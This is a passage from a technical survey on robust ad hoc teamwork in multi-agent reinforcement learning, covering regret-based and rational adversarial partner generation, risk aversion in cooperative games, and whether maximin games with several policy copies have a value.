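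Other measures of distance rule out different distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for example, is infinite if nature gives any weight to a scenario whose guessed probability is zero, so nature can never introduce a partner the designer considered impossible when it is confined to a KL ball. Aggarwal and How limit nature in a similar way by requiring rare types to stay rare.

### Uncertain rules instead of uncertain partners

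Robust Markov games use similar sets for a different purpose. There the players are unsure how the game itself behaves, perhaps because they trained in a simulator and the real robot's wheels slip more. Nature chooses the transition probabilities from a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ around the simulator's values. In the one-player case the value of a state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

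Shi and co-authors (ICML 2025) let each player's set depend on both the environment and the other players' combined behaviour. A 2026 paper by Qu and co-authors on robust value factorisation applies this kind of protection to teams that train together but then act separately.

Nature in the equation above can choose afresh at every step, while an agent in ad hoc teamwork keeps the same partner for the whole episode. These methods therefore do not fully solve the problem of unknown partners, even though a fixed partner is mathematically part of the environment. In the ten-round left-right game, the maximin agent guarantees 5 by copying its partner. If nature could swap the partner before every round, the previous round would be no guide to the next, and the agent could guarantee only 10/3. A designer who models unknown partners as unknown transition probabilities can therefore lose the benefit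 of recognising them.

### How regret breeds saboteurs

A ball around a guessed distribution over partners requires a list of possible partners. When a program creates partners during training, there is no such list in advance, so the designer has to restrict the partners themselves. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent with partners generated to maximise its regret. The paper begins with a small game that shows why these partners must be restricted. The partner chooses X or Y, the agent chooses A or B, and both receive the reward in the table.

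| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If its partner plays X, the agent earns 5 whatever it does, so it has no regret. If its partner plays Y, the agent has regret whenever it plays B. A partner that maximizes regret therefore plays Y, which is also the worst choice for the team. Using regret removes the incentive to create partners with whom the agent can gain nothing, but it doesn't reward partners for helping the team do well.

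An obvious repair is to reward the partner for being competent. Let $V^*$ be the expected return of the partner with its best response. The generator then maximises the agent's regret plus $\lambda V^*$, both measured from the start of the episode. In this game any $\lambda$ above 1/4 is enough to make the partner play X. More generally, a partner that maximises this objective satisfies

$$V^* \ge \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1} R^{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1} R^{\min},$$

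where $R^{\max}$ is the highest return any pair can achieve and $R^{\min}$ is the lowest return any partner could hold the current agent to. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the guarantee towards the maximum.

Yet this bound concerns only what the partner can achieve from the starting state with its ideal teammate. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The robot's ideal teammate keeps its distance and never triggers the stop, so the robot counts as fully competent. An agent that does come too close cannot clear the blocked kitchen. Stopping raises that agent's regret without lowering $V^*$, so the objective still rewards stopping.

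The same behaviour could come from a harmless safety rule, so Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the training objective, not of the partner. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by becoming useless in situations it reaches with the agent.

### Competence in the states that training reaches

ROTATE removes much of this incentive by measuring regret and competence throughout the episode. Let $d_{\text{agent}}$ be the distribution of states the partner visits with the agent, and $d_{\text{best}}$ the distribution it visits with its best response. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best expected return anyone could get with the partner from state $s$ onwards, and $CR(s)$ for the agent's regret from there. The generator maximises

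$$\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{agent}}}\big[CR(s) + \lambda_1 V^*(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{best}}}\big[CR(s) + \lambda_2 V^*(s)\big].$$

If the chef stops after the agent comes too close, $V^*(s)$ is now zero in all the states that follow, and the objective counts those states. The regret terms are also useful because they require the partner to be hard for the agent even in the middle of a successful episode, which discourages partners that cooperate with anyone who gives a secret opening signal.

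The proof extends to the new objective. With $\Lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, the partner's average competence over a mixture of the two state distributions is at least

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2} R^{\max} + \frac{2}{\Lambda+2} R^{\min},$$

with the maximum and minimum now also averaged over the states that partners visit. The guarantee covers the average, so a partner could still be useless in a few rarely visited states. It also assumes that the generator finds the exact maximum, which training with neural networks can't promise.

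Training repeats four steps:

1. Freeze the agent, and train a new partner together with a best response to it.
2. To estimate $V^*(s)$ in states the agent reaches, let the agent play with the partner for a random number of steps and then replace it with the best response.
3. Add the new partner to a collection of all earlier ones.
4. Train the agent with partners drawn uniformly from the collection.

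Nature has less power here than in the minimax-regret game because it designs each new partner but does not control how often the agent meets it. Wang and colleagues drew partners uniformly to avoid the stalling that Beukman and colleagues found in mazes.

A repeated matrix game shows the difference between the objectives most clearly. Two players each choose H, T or S for up to five rounds. The reward is 1 if they match on H or T and 0 if they mismatch, but if either player chooses S, the reward is −1 and the game ends. Partners trained to maximize regret measured only from the start of the game chose S almost with certainty after more than a third of the 341 histories that leave the game running, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

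The larger test used Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect apples on a grid, and the five standard Overcooked layouts. Each task had 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners, and each method had six training runs. ROTATE had the highest average return, scaled by the best known return with each partner, on five of the six tasks. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, a layout where each cook can make soup alone. Training against an adversary that simply minimised the agent's return worked best there, but it was the worst baseline in foraging and in Forced Coordination, where the players depend on each other. An unrestricted adversary seems to do damage mainly when the agent can't manage without its partner.

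More competence was not always better. In the Counter Circuit layout, intermediate values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gave the best results with new partners, while in foraging higher values kept helping. The designer therefore still has to tune both values for each task. ROTATE also requires a lot of computation, because it trains a new partner and a new best response from scratch in every cycle.

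### Keeping the adversary rational

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) rules out sabotage in another way, by allowing an adversary to choose a policy $\nu$ only if $\nu$ is a best response to some policy $\pi'$. The adversary's behavior must therefore be sensible with at least one partner, though it may still be a poor match for the agent.

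Suppose the partner in the left-right game also receives the reward and has a third option, leaving, which gives both players −1. An unrestricted adversary always leaves, so the agent gets −1 whatever it does and has nothing to learn. A rational adversary never leaves, because going left or right is always better for the partner. It can only go left, go right or, when the agent's choice makes both equally good, mix the two. The solution is again for the agent to go left a third of the time and earn 1/3.

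It is hard to impose this condition directly, since the program would have to search over all the teammates for whom a partner might be ideal. Rational Policy Gradient splits the adversary in two:

1. A *base agent* learns only to maximise its own reward, playing with a special teammate called the manipulator.
2. The manipulator predicts how the base agent's policy will change after one or more learning steps.
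3. It adjusts its own play so that the changed base agent will score badly with the victim, the agent under attack.
4. After training, the designer discards the manipulator and keeps the base agent.

The manipulator's goal is to do damage, but it can do so only by choosing which partners the base agent learns to cooperate with. The base agent also plays a few episodes with the victim so that it doesn't behave strangely merely because it has never played with such a partner.

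Lauffer and colleagues first applied the method to adversarial diversity, which trains a set of policies, each to do well with copies of itself and badly with the others. In the Cramped Room kitchen, the ordinary version scored 240 when agents played with themselves and 1.25 when they played with each other. An earlier remedy, CoMeDi, scored 220 and 2, respectively. Under both methods, agents stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop unfamiliar partners from finishing a dish. With the rationality condition, both scores were 240. This kitchen has hardly any incompatible ways of cooking well, so the earlier low scores had come from sabotage.

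A rational partner can still make an agent fail badly. In the same kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent had learned to move clockwise around its partner, and the adversary moved the other way. This failure is much more useful to discover than a blocked dispenser, because the designer can train the agent to handle both directions.

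Lauffer and colleagues also attacked agents in a coin-collecting game where players couldn't see each other. Both players earn a reward when they meet carrying coins of the same colour. The table shows average rewards for four of the agents they attacked.

| Victim's training | At the end of training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary minimising reward | Rational adversary maximising regret |
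|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Rational adversarial diversity | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Rational reward-minimising adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational regret-maximising adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary is useless for comparing agents because it reduces every score to zero. The rational attacks do separate them, but a good score against such an attack may mean that the attack failed to find a weakness. In the self-play row, the rational adversary only got the agent's score down to 0.96, although one rational partner can hold it to 0.16. An adversary that truly minimised the agent's reward would have brought it down to 0.16 or lower.

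Rationality and ROTATE's competence condition exclude different partners. The robot chef is rational in Lauffer and colleagues' sense, because it is ideal for a teammate who keeps clear, but it is incompetent once it has stopped. Conversely, ROTATE makes bad behaviour costly without forbidding it. The difference matters in a game that Lauffer and colleagues use for another purpose, to show how adversarial diversity can reward sabotage:

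| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

D is worse than C whatever the agent does, so a rational partner never plays D. But if the agent currently plays B, D produces a regret of 1.9 and C a regret of 1. Under ROTATE's objective, the partner would prefer D unless $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ were above 18. The stricter condition slows training, however. Adding manipulators made adversarial diversity about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that their method always ends with rational partners.

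### When caution helps cooperation and when it destroys it

Two papers from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about making a cooperative agent cautious. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, charge nature for every departure from the partner's actual policy, instead of setting a hard limit. If the partner plays $\nu$, the agent maximises

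$$\min_{\nu'} \Big[ U(\pi, \nu') + \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu', \nu) \Big].$$

When $\tau$ is close to 0, departures cost so much that the agent just maximises its average return. When $\tau$ is very large, they cost almost nothing and the agent plays maximin. With a partner who goes left half the time in the left-right game, the solution is

$$p = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2 \ln 2}{3\tau}$$

for $\tau$ above 0.69, and $p = 1$ below that. The agent goes left 80% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 56% at $\tau = 2$. A price on departures thus gives the gradual change that the ball did not.

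Qu and colleagues are mainly concerned with free-riding. In their simplest example, two players each earn 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces a player's payoff by 0.4. One player can end up doing all the work while the other learns to do nothing, and two players who have learned to do nothing fail when paired. A risk-averse free-rider takes into account that its partner might stop working, so it starts to contribute. Qu and colleagues prove that for two players in games of this type, enough risk aversion rules out any given degree of free-riding.

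They also prove that in some games with diminishing returns to total effort, the shared reward rises with risk aversion. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target. With the randomness parameter set to 1, each robot supplies on average $1/(3-\tau)$ of the required force, where $\tau$ is the level of risk aversion. This share rises from a third without risk aversion to half at $\tau = 1$. Each robot's own utility, which includes a penalty for pushing, rises from its value at the ordinary equilibrium to a peak at $\tau = 0.5$, then falls.

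In practice the method trains a separate adversary for each agent and penalises it for straying from the real partner's policy. Qu and colleagues compared this with independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent learns separately. In an Overcooked-style kitchen where every movement carried a penalty of 0.2, the standard agents always ended up free-riding. Agents trained with adversaries did not, and they scored higher in training and with unfamiliar partners. They scored slightly lower in training in a game where two agents chase a third, but held up better with new teammates. The researchers also trained pairs of language models to debate school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models got right was 2.8% to 19.3% higher than with the standard method, with the largest gain from 0.711 to 0.848. However, most of the unfamiliar partners came from the same two training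 methods, and the main comparison didn't include agents trained on a varied pool.

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies a stag hunt in which two players get 5 each if both hunt stag, a player who hunts stag alone gets −5, and hunting hare gives 2 whatever the partner does. A player who cares only about the average return should hunt stag if the partner does so at least 70% of the time. A cautious player subtracts $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the return, which lowers the value of stag but not of hare. At $\beta = 1$, the partner would have to hunt stag about 94% of the time. (The paper's printed formula gives a smaller increase because it divides by the spread of the payoffs, which should cancel.) In simulations where the partner's behaviour was 40% noise, the cautious agents' final cooperation rate fell to about 0.5, while agents that ignored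 or sought risk stayed above 0.9.

Ganguly and colleagues propose applying caution to learning instead of to rewards. Their agent makes smaller updates after hunting stag when its partner is unpredictable. In their tests it hunted stag more than 92% of the time despite heavy noise. Their claim that this lowers the 70% threshold is doubtful. At the threshold both actions earn 2 on average, so the average reward the agent compares each action with is also 2. The expected update is therefore zero, and it stays zero when updates are made smaller. Smaller updates could still protect cooperation by slowing the agent's reaction to a run of bad luck.

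The two papers use very similar forms of caution. Ganguly and colleagues start from a risk measure equivalent to a worst case over a KL ball, which they approximate with the standard deviation. Qu and colleagues penalize the same KL divergence. The games differ most in which action is safe. In the free-riding game, working guarantees a payoff of 0.6, while the payoff from idling depends on the partner. In the stag hunt, the safe action is hunting hare, and the payoff from cooperating depends on the partner. Applying Qu and colleagues' formula to both games, and comparing only the two pure actions, confirms this difference. At $\tau = 1$, a player in the free-riding game works unless the partner works more than 71% of the time, up from 60% without caution. At $\tau = 0.1$, a player in the stag hunt needs the partner to hunt stag 80% of the time before doing the same, up from 70% without caution.

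The tests also differ in when learning stops. Qu and colleagues finish training before they introduce new partners, while Ganguly and colleagues measure whether an agent keeps cooperating as it continues to learn from a noisy partner. A few bad rounds can't teach an agent to stop cooperating if it can no longer learn. But this difference doesn't remove the conflict, because a cautious agent trained on the stag hunt may settle on hare before it meets a new partner. Ganguly and colleagues therefore go too far when they call worst-case methods counterproductive in cooperative settings generally, and a designer who wants to use Qu and colleagues' method should first check what an agent would do if it couldn't rely on its partner at all.

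## Whether the game has an equilibrium

If the maximin game has a value, meaning that the result is the same whichever side moves first, a maximin policy is a best reply to nature's worst distribution. Villin and colleagues state that the game has a value whenever the background population is finite. Their argument holds when each scenario contains one focal copy. It fails when several copies play and randomize independently, and some small games of this kind have no value.

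### The proof for one focal copy

Suppose there are finitely many scenarios, each with one focal copy, and play stops after $T$ steps. The agent then has finitely many deterministic policies, so the designer could in principle write the game as a table with a row for each deterministic policy $d$, a column for each scenario $\sigma$ and the utility $U(d, \sigma)$ in each cell. The designer chooses a row and nature chooses a column.

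John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers every finite table of this kind. If the designer draws the row with probabilities $\phi$ and nature draws the column with probabilities $\beta$, the expected utility is

$$U(\phi, \beta) = \sum_d \sum_\sigma \phi(d)\, \beta(\sigma)\, U(d, \sigma),$$

and the theorem states that

$$\max_\phi \min_\beta U(\phi, \beta) = \min_\beta \max_\phi U(\phi, \beta).$$

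*Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) relates this theorem to the duality theorem for linear programs, which are problems of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The designer looks for the largest $v$ such that some $\phi$ earns at least $v$ in every column. Nature looks for the smallest $w$ such that some $\beta$ holds every row to at most $w$. When they use this $\phi$ and this $\beta$, the average utility is at least $v$ and at most $w$, so $v$ can't exceed $w$. The duality theorem implies that the largest $v$ equals the smallest $w$.

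This settles the question for mixed policies. Kuhn's theorem (1953) extends the result to agents that randomise at each step, provided they have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never forget what they have seen or done. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) states that in a finite game with perfect recall, a player can replace any mixed strategy with an equivalent one that randomises at each step. The converse also holds, so any strategy that randomises at each step has an equivalent mixed strategy.

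1. **From a policy to a mixed policy.** Before play, draw an action from $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$ for every possible history $h$, separately for each one. The result is a deterministic policy. The history grows at every step, so the agent uses each stored action at most once, and drawing it early makes no difference.
2. **From a mixed policy to a policy.** Let $D(h)$ be the set of deterministic policies that would have chosen all the agent's own actions in $h$. After $h$, choose action $a$ with probability

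$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{d \in D(h),\; d(h) = a} \phi(d)}{\sum_{d \in D(h)} \phi(d)}.$$

Villin and colleagues write the connection as $\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_d \phi(d)\, d(a \mid h)$, which averages over all deterministic policies, including those that would never have led to $h$. Kuhn's formula excludes those policies. The difference matters when the designer starts from a mixed policy. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before two rounds of the left-right game and then goes left twice or right twice. Kuhn's formula gives a policy that tosses a coin in the first round and repeats its own move in the second, while Villin and colleagues' formula gives one that tosses a new coin in each round. With a partner who copies the agent's previous move, repeating earns 0.75 on average in the second round and tossing again earns 0.375. The conclusion about one focal copy still holds, because Kuhn's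 formula can replace theirs.

Every policy therefore has a mixed policy with the same utility in every scenario, and vice versa, so the value of the table is the value of the maximin game. The proof also covers minimax regret, where each cell contains $U^*(\sigma) - U(d, \sigma)$ instead. (It doesn't cover Bayes-optimal regret, whose benchmark changes with $\beta$.)

### Several copies with separate coins

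Now let $c$ copies run the same policy in one scenario, each making its own random choices. This is like each copy drawing its own deterministic policy from $\phi$, so the utility is

$$U(\phi, \sigma) = \sum_{d_1} \cdots \sum_{d_c} \phi(d_1) \cdots \phi(d_c)\; U(d_1, \dots, d_c; \sigma).$$

This is a polynomial of degree $c$ in the probabilities $\phi(d)$, but the minimax theorem for tables needs a linear function. Villin and colleagues' proof uses $\sum_d \phi(d)\, U(d, \sigma)$ for every scenario, which would be right only if all the copies drew the same $d$. But they define a policy as giving a single agent's action probabilities from that agent's own history, so the copies draw separately. When they discuss training, they recognise that several copies turn a scenario into a multi-agent problem, and they use older versions of the policy as the other copies. However, they claim that a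 value exists without qualifying the claim for scenarios with several copies.

The claim is false in two small games. The first is a version of a game that Celli and Gatti use for a team facing an adversary, but the calculations for both are new.

In the *matching game*, three players each choose A or B once. Two of them are copies, and the third is a partner who always plays A or always plays B. The copies earn 1 if all three match and nothing otherwise. Nature may use only these two scenarios. (Otherwise it could put one copy between an A-player and a B-player, who never match, and every policy would have a worst case of 0.)

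If the policy plays A with probability $p$, its utility is $p^2$ with an A-player and $(1-p)^2$ with a B-player. The smaller of the two is highest at $p = 1/2$, where both are 1/4, so a designer who commits first can guarantee at most 1/4.

If nature commits first to a share $\beta$ of A-players, the copies earn $\beta p^2 + (1-\beta)(1-p)^2$ on average. This is convex in $p$, so the designer does best either by always playing A, which earns $\beta$, or by always playing B, which earns $1-\beta$. Nature's best choice is therefore an even mix, which lets the designer earn 1/2. The designer earns only 1/4 when committing first, so the game has no value.

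The shortened list of scenarios could explain this, so the *three-action game* uses the full list and satisfies every condition of Villin and colleagues' claim. Two players each choose A, B or C once, and the table shows what a player earns.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player plays C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

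The background population has one member, who always plays C. The two scenarios are therefore one copy of the policy with the C-player, and self-play. Let the policy play A, B and C with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$. With the C-player it earns $x$ on average. In self-play, both copies earn 1 with probability $y^2$, and exactly one of them earns 1 with probability $2xz$, so the average per copy is $y^2 + xz$.

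Suppose the designer commits first. For a given $x$, the self-play utility bends upwards in $y$, so it is highest when $y = 0$ or $y = 1 - x$. With $y = 0$ it is $x(1-x)$, which is never more than 1/4. With $y = 1 - x$ the policy never plays C, and the worst case is best where the two utilities are equal:

$$x = (1-x)^2, \qquad x = \frac{3 - \sqrt{5}}{2} \approx 0.382.$$

If nature commits first, the designer can always earn at least 1/2, because playing A earns the probability of the C-player, playing B earns the probability of self-play, and one of these is at least 1/2. If nature mixes the two evenly, the designer can't earn more than 1/2, since $x + y^2 + xz \le x + y + z = 1$. The value is therefore 1/2 when nature commits first, compared with about 0.382 when the designer does.

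The best attainable utility is 1 in all four scenarios of these games, so regret is 1 minus utility and the minimax-regret versions have no equilibrium either. Depending on who commits first, the worst regret is 3/4 or 1/2 in the matching game and about 0.618 or 1/2 in the three-action game.

### One coin for all the copies

The copies do better if one shared coin toss before each game decides whether they all play A or all play B. In the matching game they then average 1/2 with either partner. In the three-action game they average 1/2 with the C-player, scoring only when the coin picks A, and 1/2 in self-play, scoring only when it picks B.

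| Game | Designer first, separate coins | Nature first | Shared coin, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three-action game | 0.382 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A shared coin closes the gap in any finite game. The designer draws a whole policy at random and gives it to every copy, and the copies may still make separate random choices while following it. Utility is linear in the probabilities of this draw, so the game has a value again. This value is the same as when nature moves first, because a designer who already knows $\beta$ can pick the best policy and gains nothing from the draw. The coin therefore raises what the designer can guarantee to this value, and adds nothing if there was no gap. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) proves a similar result for two opposing teams: if their game already has a saddle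 point, random signals unrelated to the state of the world help neither side.

Game theorists have studied the same difficulty for teams whose members may follow different policies. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) considered a team with a common payoff facing one adversary. The members randomise independently, choosing strategies that together give the highest guaranteed payoff. The paper's main result, as summarised by Schulman and Vazirani (2019) in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, is that the adversary always has a reply that forms a Nash equilibrium with these strategies, meaning that no single player can gain by changing strategy.

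A Nash equilibrium of this kind can exist in a game without a value. In the matching game, suppose both copies toss separate coins and nature mixes the partners evenly. If one copy switches to always playing A, the team still earns 1/4, so neither copy gains by changing alone. If both switch to A, the team earns 1/2. The designer changes all the copies at once and would make that switch, so the coin tosses and the even mix are not an equilibrium between the designer and nature. Tossing separate coins is the designer's worst policy against an even mix.

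How much can separate coins cost? When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each of $k$ team members has $m$ actions, Schulman and Vazirani's bound implies that

$$v_{\text{separate}} \ge \frac{v_{\text{shared}}}{m^{k-1}}.$$

Their construction gives identical strategies to members who behave alike, so the bound also covers copies. The matching game meets the bound exactly, at 1/4, which is half of 1/2. The best separate policy can play actions with different frequencies from the shared one. In the three-action game, the shared coin picks A half the time. Copies that each picked A half the time independently would earn only 1/4 in self-play, less than the 0.382 they can guarantee by playing A less often.

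The bound is very weak for long games because each deterministic policy counts as an action. Celli and Gatti construct games in which the loss grows without limit as the game tree gets larger. They also compare a shared coin with a stronger aid, a channel that lets teammates talk during play. In a game where the team must match the adversary's move, the team earns 1 if one teammate can see the move and report it, but only $1/m$ with just a shared coin. In their tests on random games, though, the team lost very little without this channel, so large losses may occur only in carefully built games like these.

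A shared coin is often practical in ad hoc teamwork. Villin and colleagues assume that the designer controls the copies, and copies on different machines could compute the same random number from the date and a secret key. The copies need a new draw for each episode, because a fleet that permanently kept a draw of A would earn nothing in a town where everyone plays B. Partners must also be unable to predict the draw, or they could respond to it.

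### What a designer keeps without a value

A maximin policy exists even when the game has no value. The possible action probabilities form a closed and bounded set, and the utility in each scenario changes continuously with them, however many copies of the policy play. The minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, so it has a maximum on the set. The same argument shows that a minimax-regret policy exists.

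The worst-case guarantee also holds, because the utility of a fixed policy is still a weighted average over scenarios. According to *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016), the best guarantee for teams in general also always exists, and the strategies that achieve it are unique except in degenerate cases.

Without an equilibrium, the designer loses optimality under nature's worst distribution. In the matching game, the maximin policy isn't a best reply to any distribution, because the best reply is either to always play A or to always play B. Wald's method of checking a solution also fails, because it needs a distribution under which no policy earns more than the guaranteed amount. In the matching game, under every distribution some policy earns at least 1/2, but the best guarantee is 1/4. A designer who sees a gap between these two numbers can't tell from the gap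 alone whether training is unfinished or the game has no value.

Having several copies of the policy in a scenario doesn't always prevent the game from having a value. Villin and colleagues' three-round prisoner's dilemma includes self-play, so their proof doesn't cover it, but the maximin game still has a value of 3. The designer can guarantee 3, and no policy can earn more than that with the constant defector. Whenever one scenario caps the utility at the designer's best guarantee, both orders of play give the same value. Their cooking experiments also include self-play, but no similar argument shows whether a value exists there.

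Randomising separately can even be useful. If two copies earn 1 only when they choose different actions, their utility is $2p(1-p)$, which is *concave*, meaning that it bends downwards. Concave utilities are enough for the game to have a value when nature's choice enters linearly. Aggarwal and How assume this concavity to prove that their minimax-regret equilibria exist. The assumption is reasonable for a team that shares its random draws, but it can fail for teammates who randomise separately, as it does for $p^2$ in the matching game.

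### Infinitely many partners

Real partners don't come from a finite list, and even the left-right game has infinitely many possible ones. Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 handles many such cases. It requires both sides to choose from convex sets, meaning that a mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted, and at least one set to be compact, which in finitely many dimensions means closed and bounded. The utility must also satisfy mild continuity conditions and two conditions on its shape:

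- **Quasi-concave in the designer's choice.** Between two choices, the utility never falls below the lower of their two utilities.
- **Quasi-convex in nature's choice.** Between two choices, the utility never rises above the higher of their two utilities.

With one focal copy in a finite game, these conditions hold for any infinite set of partners. The designer chooses probabilities over finitely many deterministic policies, the possible choices form a compact convex set, and utility is linear in each side's probabilities. The only complication is that nature may not have a best distribution. Suppose the agent earns $1/n$ with partner number $n$ whatever it does. Nature can bring the utility arbitrarily close to 0 by choosing later partners, but can't make it equal 0.

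The matching game shows why the condition on the designer's side matters. Both $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$ are quasi-concave, since the first only rises with $p$ and the second only falls, but their average is not, because it dips in the middle.

If the game has two players and the pool contains every possible partner policy, nature can do as well with a single policy as with a distribution, because by Kuhn's theorem a single partner who randomises at each step can reproduce any mixture of partners. In the one-shot left-right game, a partner who goes left a third of the time is as bad for the agent as a population in which a third of partners always go left. With two or more partners, a distribution can do more than fixed individual policies because it can correlate the partners' behaviour.

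Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem does not require convexity or concavity. If both sides choose from compact sets and the utility is continuous, the game has an equilibrium in which each side draws its choice at random. A designer with several copies draws one policy for all of them, so the theorem requires the shared coin.

In Bongole and colleagues' result for regret, the designer can also draw a policy at random. The result requires regret to be bounded and continuous and the set of possible environments to be compact. In a finite game, the set of all partner policies meets these conditions, because the partners' action probabilities form a compact set and a slight change in those probabilities changes the utility and the regret only slightly.

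For teams whose members randomise separately, *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) shows that an equilibrium also exists when the strategy sets are infinite, compact and convex, provided the payoff meets further conditions. Even with such an equilibrium, the value of the game can still depend on which side chooses first, as it does in the matching game.

The game may have no value when neither side's strategy set is compact. Suppose an agent must decide in advance how many rounds to wait for a partner, and earns 1 if the partner arrives in time and 0 otherwise. Neither the waiting time nor the arrival time has an upper limit. The maximin value is 0, because nature can respond to any policy with an arrival so late that the agent has almost certainly left. The minimax value is 1, because the agent can wait long enough to meet the partner almost certainly under any distribution of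 arrival times. This gap exists even with one agent and unlimited randomisation. A fixed horizon removes it, because the agent can wait until the end.

### When nature can't mix its priors

The existence proof also needs nature's set of distributions to be convex. The ball around a best guess is convex, so limiting nature to this ball causes no difficulty when there is one focal copy. Other sets, such as the Dirichlet-product priors, are not convex. A Dirichlet-product prior describes uncertainty about a decision process with a separate Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, for the transitions after each state and action. Averaging two such priors usually produces something outside the family. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the game has a value when nature must choose a prior of this kind.

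The left-right game has no equilibrium if nature must choose only left-goers or only right-goers, rather than a mixture. An agent that moves first can guarantee only 1/3, because nature can then choose whichever type is worse for the agent. If nature moves first, the agent knows which type it will meet and earns at least 1/2. If mixtures were allowed, the value would be 1/3 whichever player moved first.

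In a more realistic case, the designer assumes that partners are drawn independently. Suppose one agent meets two partners, each of whom always plays A or always plays B, and the agent earns 1 unless all three play the same action. Let each partner be an A-player with probability $q$, independently of the other. If the designer commits first, the best policy is to toss a coin between A and B. Nature replies with $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, and the agent earns 1/2. If nature commits first, its best choice is $q = 1/2$, and the agent earns 3/4. The order matters here because nature cannot correlate the two partners' types. If it could send two A-players half the time and two B-players otherwise, it would hold the agent to 1/2 in either order.

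Neither example settles the question about Dirichlet-product priors, but both suggest a practical remedy, which is to let nature mix the priors in a family. This does not weaken a policy's guarantee, because any minimum that holds for every prior in the family also holds for their mixtures. In a finite game with one focal copy, mixing restores the value. A program that searches only the original family for the worst prior may return one that is not least favourable.

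### Limited memory and fixed networks

The game can also lack a value because the designer's set of policies is too small. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that this is generally so if the agent must be deterministic. In the one-shot left-right game, a deterministic agent guarantees 0 when it moves first and earns 1/3 when nature moves first. With two rounds, the game has a value even under this restriction, because the maximin agent does not need to randomise.

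A game with only one agent can also lack a value if the agent forgets. Suppose an agent makes two moves with a partner who always plays A or always plays B, and earns 1 if both moves match the partner. The agent sees nothing between moves and can't remember whether it has already moved, so it plays A with the same probability $p$ each time. Its utility is $p^2$ with an A-player and $(1-p)^2$ with a B-player, as in the matching game, and the two orders again give 1/4 and 1/2. An agent that can't remember its own coin toss is in the same position as two copies that can't share one. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out that equilibria for teams are also useful for analysing a single player with imperfect recall. In this example, remembering one bit restores the value, because the agent can toss a coin at the start, store the result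 and use it for both moves.

A related problem arises with neural networks, such as the recurrent networks that Villin and colleagues used for the cooking game. A network of fixed size can represent only some policies, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally produce one that behaves like the first half the time and like the second otherwise. The set of representable policies may therefore lack the mixtures that the minimax theorem needs, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a value may not exist for such policies.

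The designer can avoid this problem by training several networks and drawing one before each episode. If there are finitely many networks and scenarios, the game is again played on a finite table, so it has a value. The designer needs to draw from no more networks than there are scenarios, so 11 would be enough for the 11 training scenarios in each kitchen.

The value also stays close to that of the full game if the networks are good enough. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the available networks, and suppose that for every $\beta$ at least one of them comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable utility $U^*(\beta)$. If $v$ is the value with all policies allowed and a shared draw for any copies, then

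$$\min_\beta \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{N}} U(\pi, \beta) \;\ge\; \min_\beta \big[ U^*(\beta) - \varepsilon \big] = v - \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the value of the game on the networks' payoff table, so some random mixture of the networks guarantees an expected payoff of at least $v - \varepsilon$ in every scenario. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a matching result for nature's side of the regret game. If nature picks the worst prior against policies that are all within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, every agent's average regret under that prior is at least the true value minus $\varepsilon$.

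## How hard an exact equilibrium is to compute

When each scenario has one focal copy, the maximin game has a value, and a linear program over the table of deterministic policies would find it. But the table is usually too large to write down, so exact solvers have to find the few policies needed for an equilibrium without listing the rest. So far they can do this only for small problems.

### One policy for several environments

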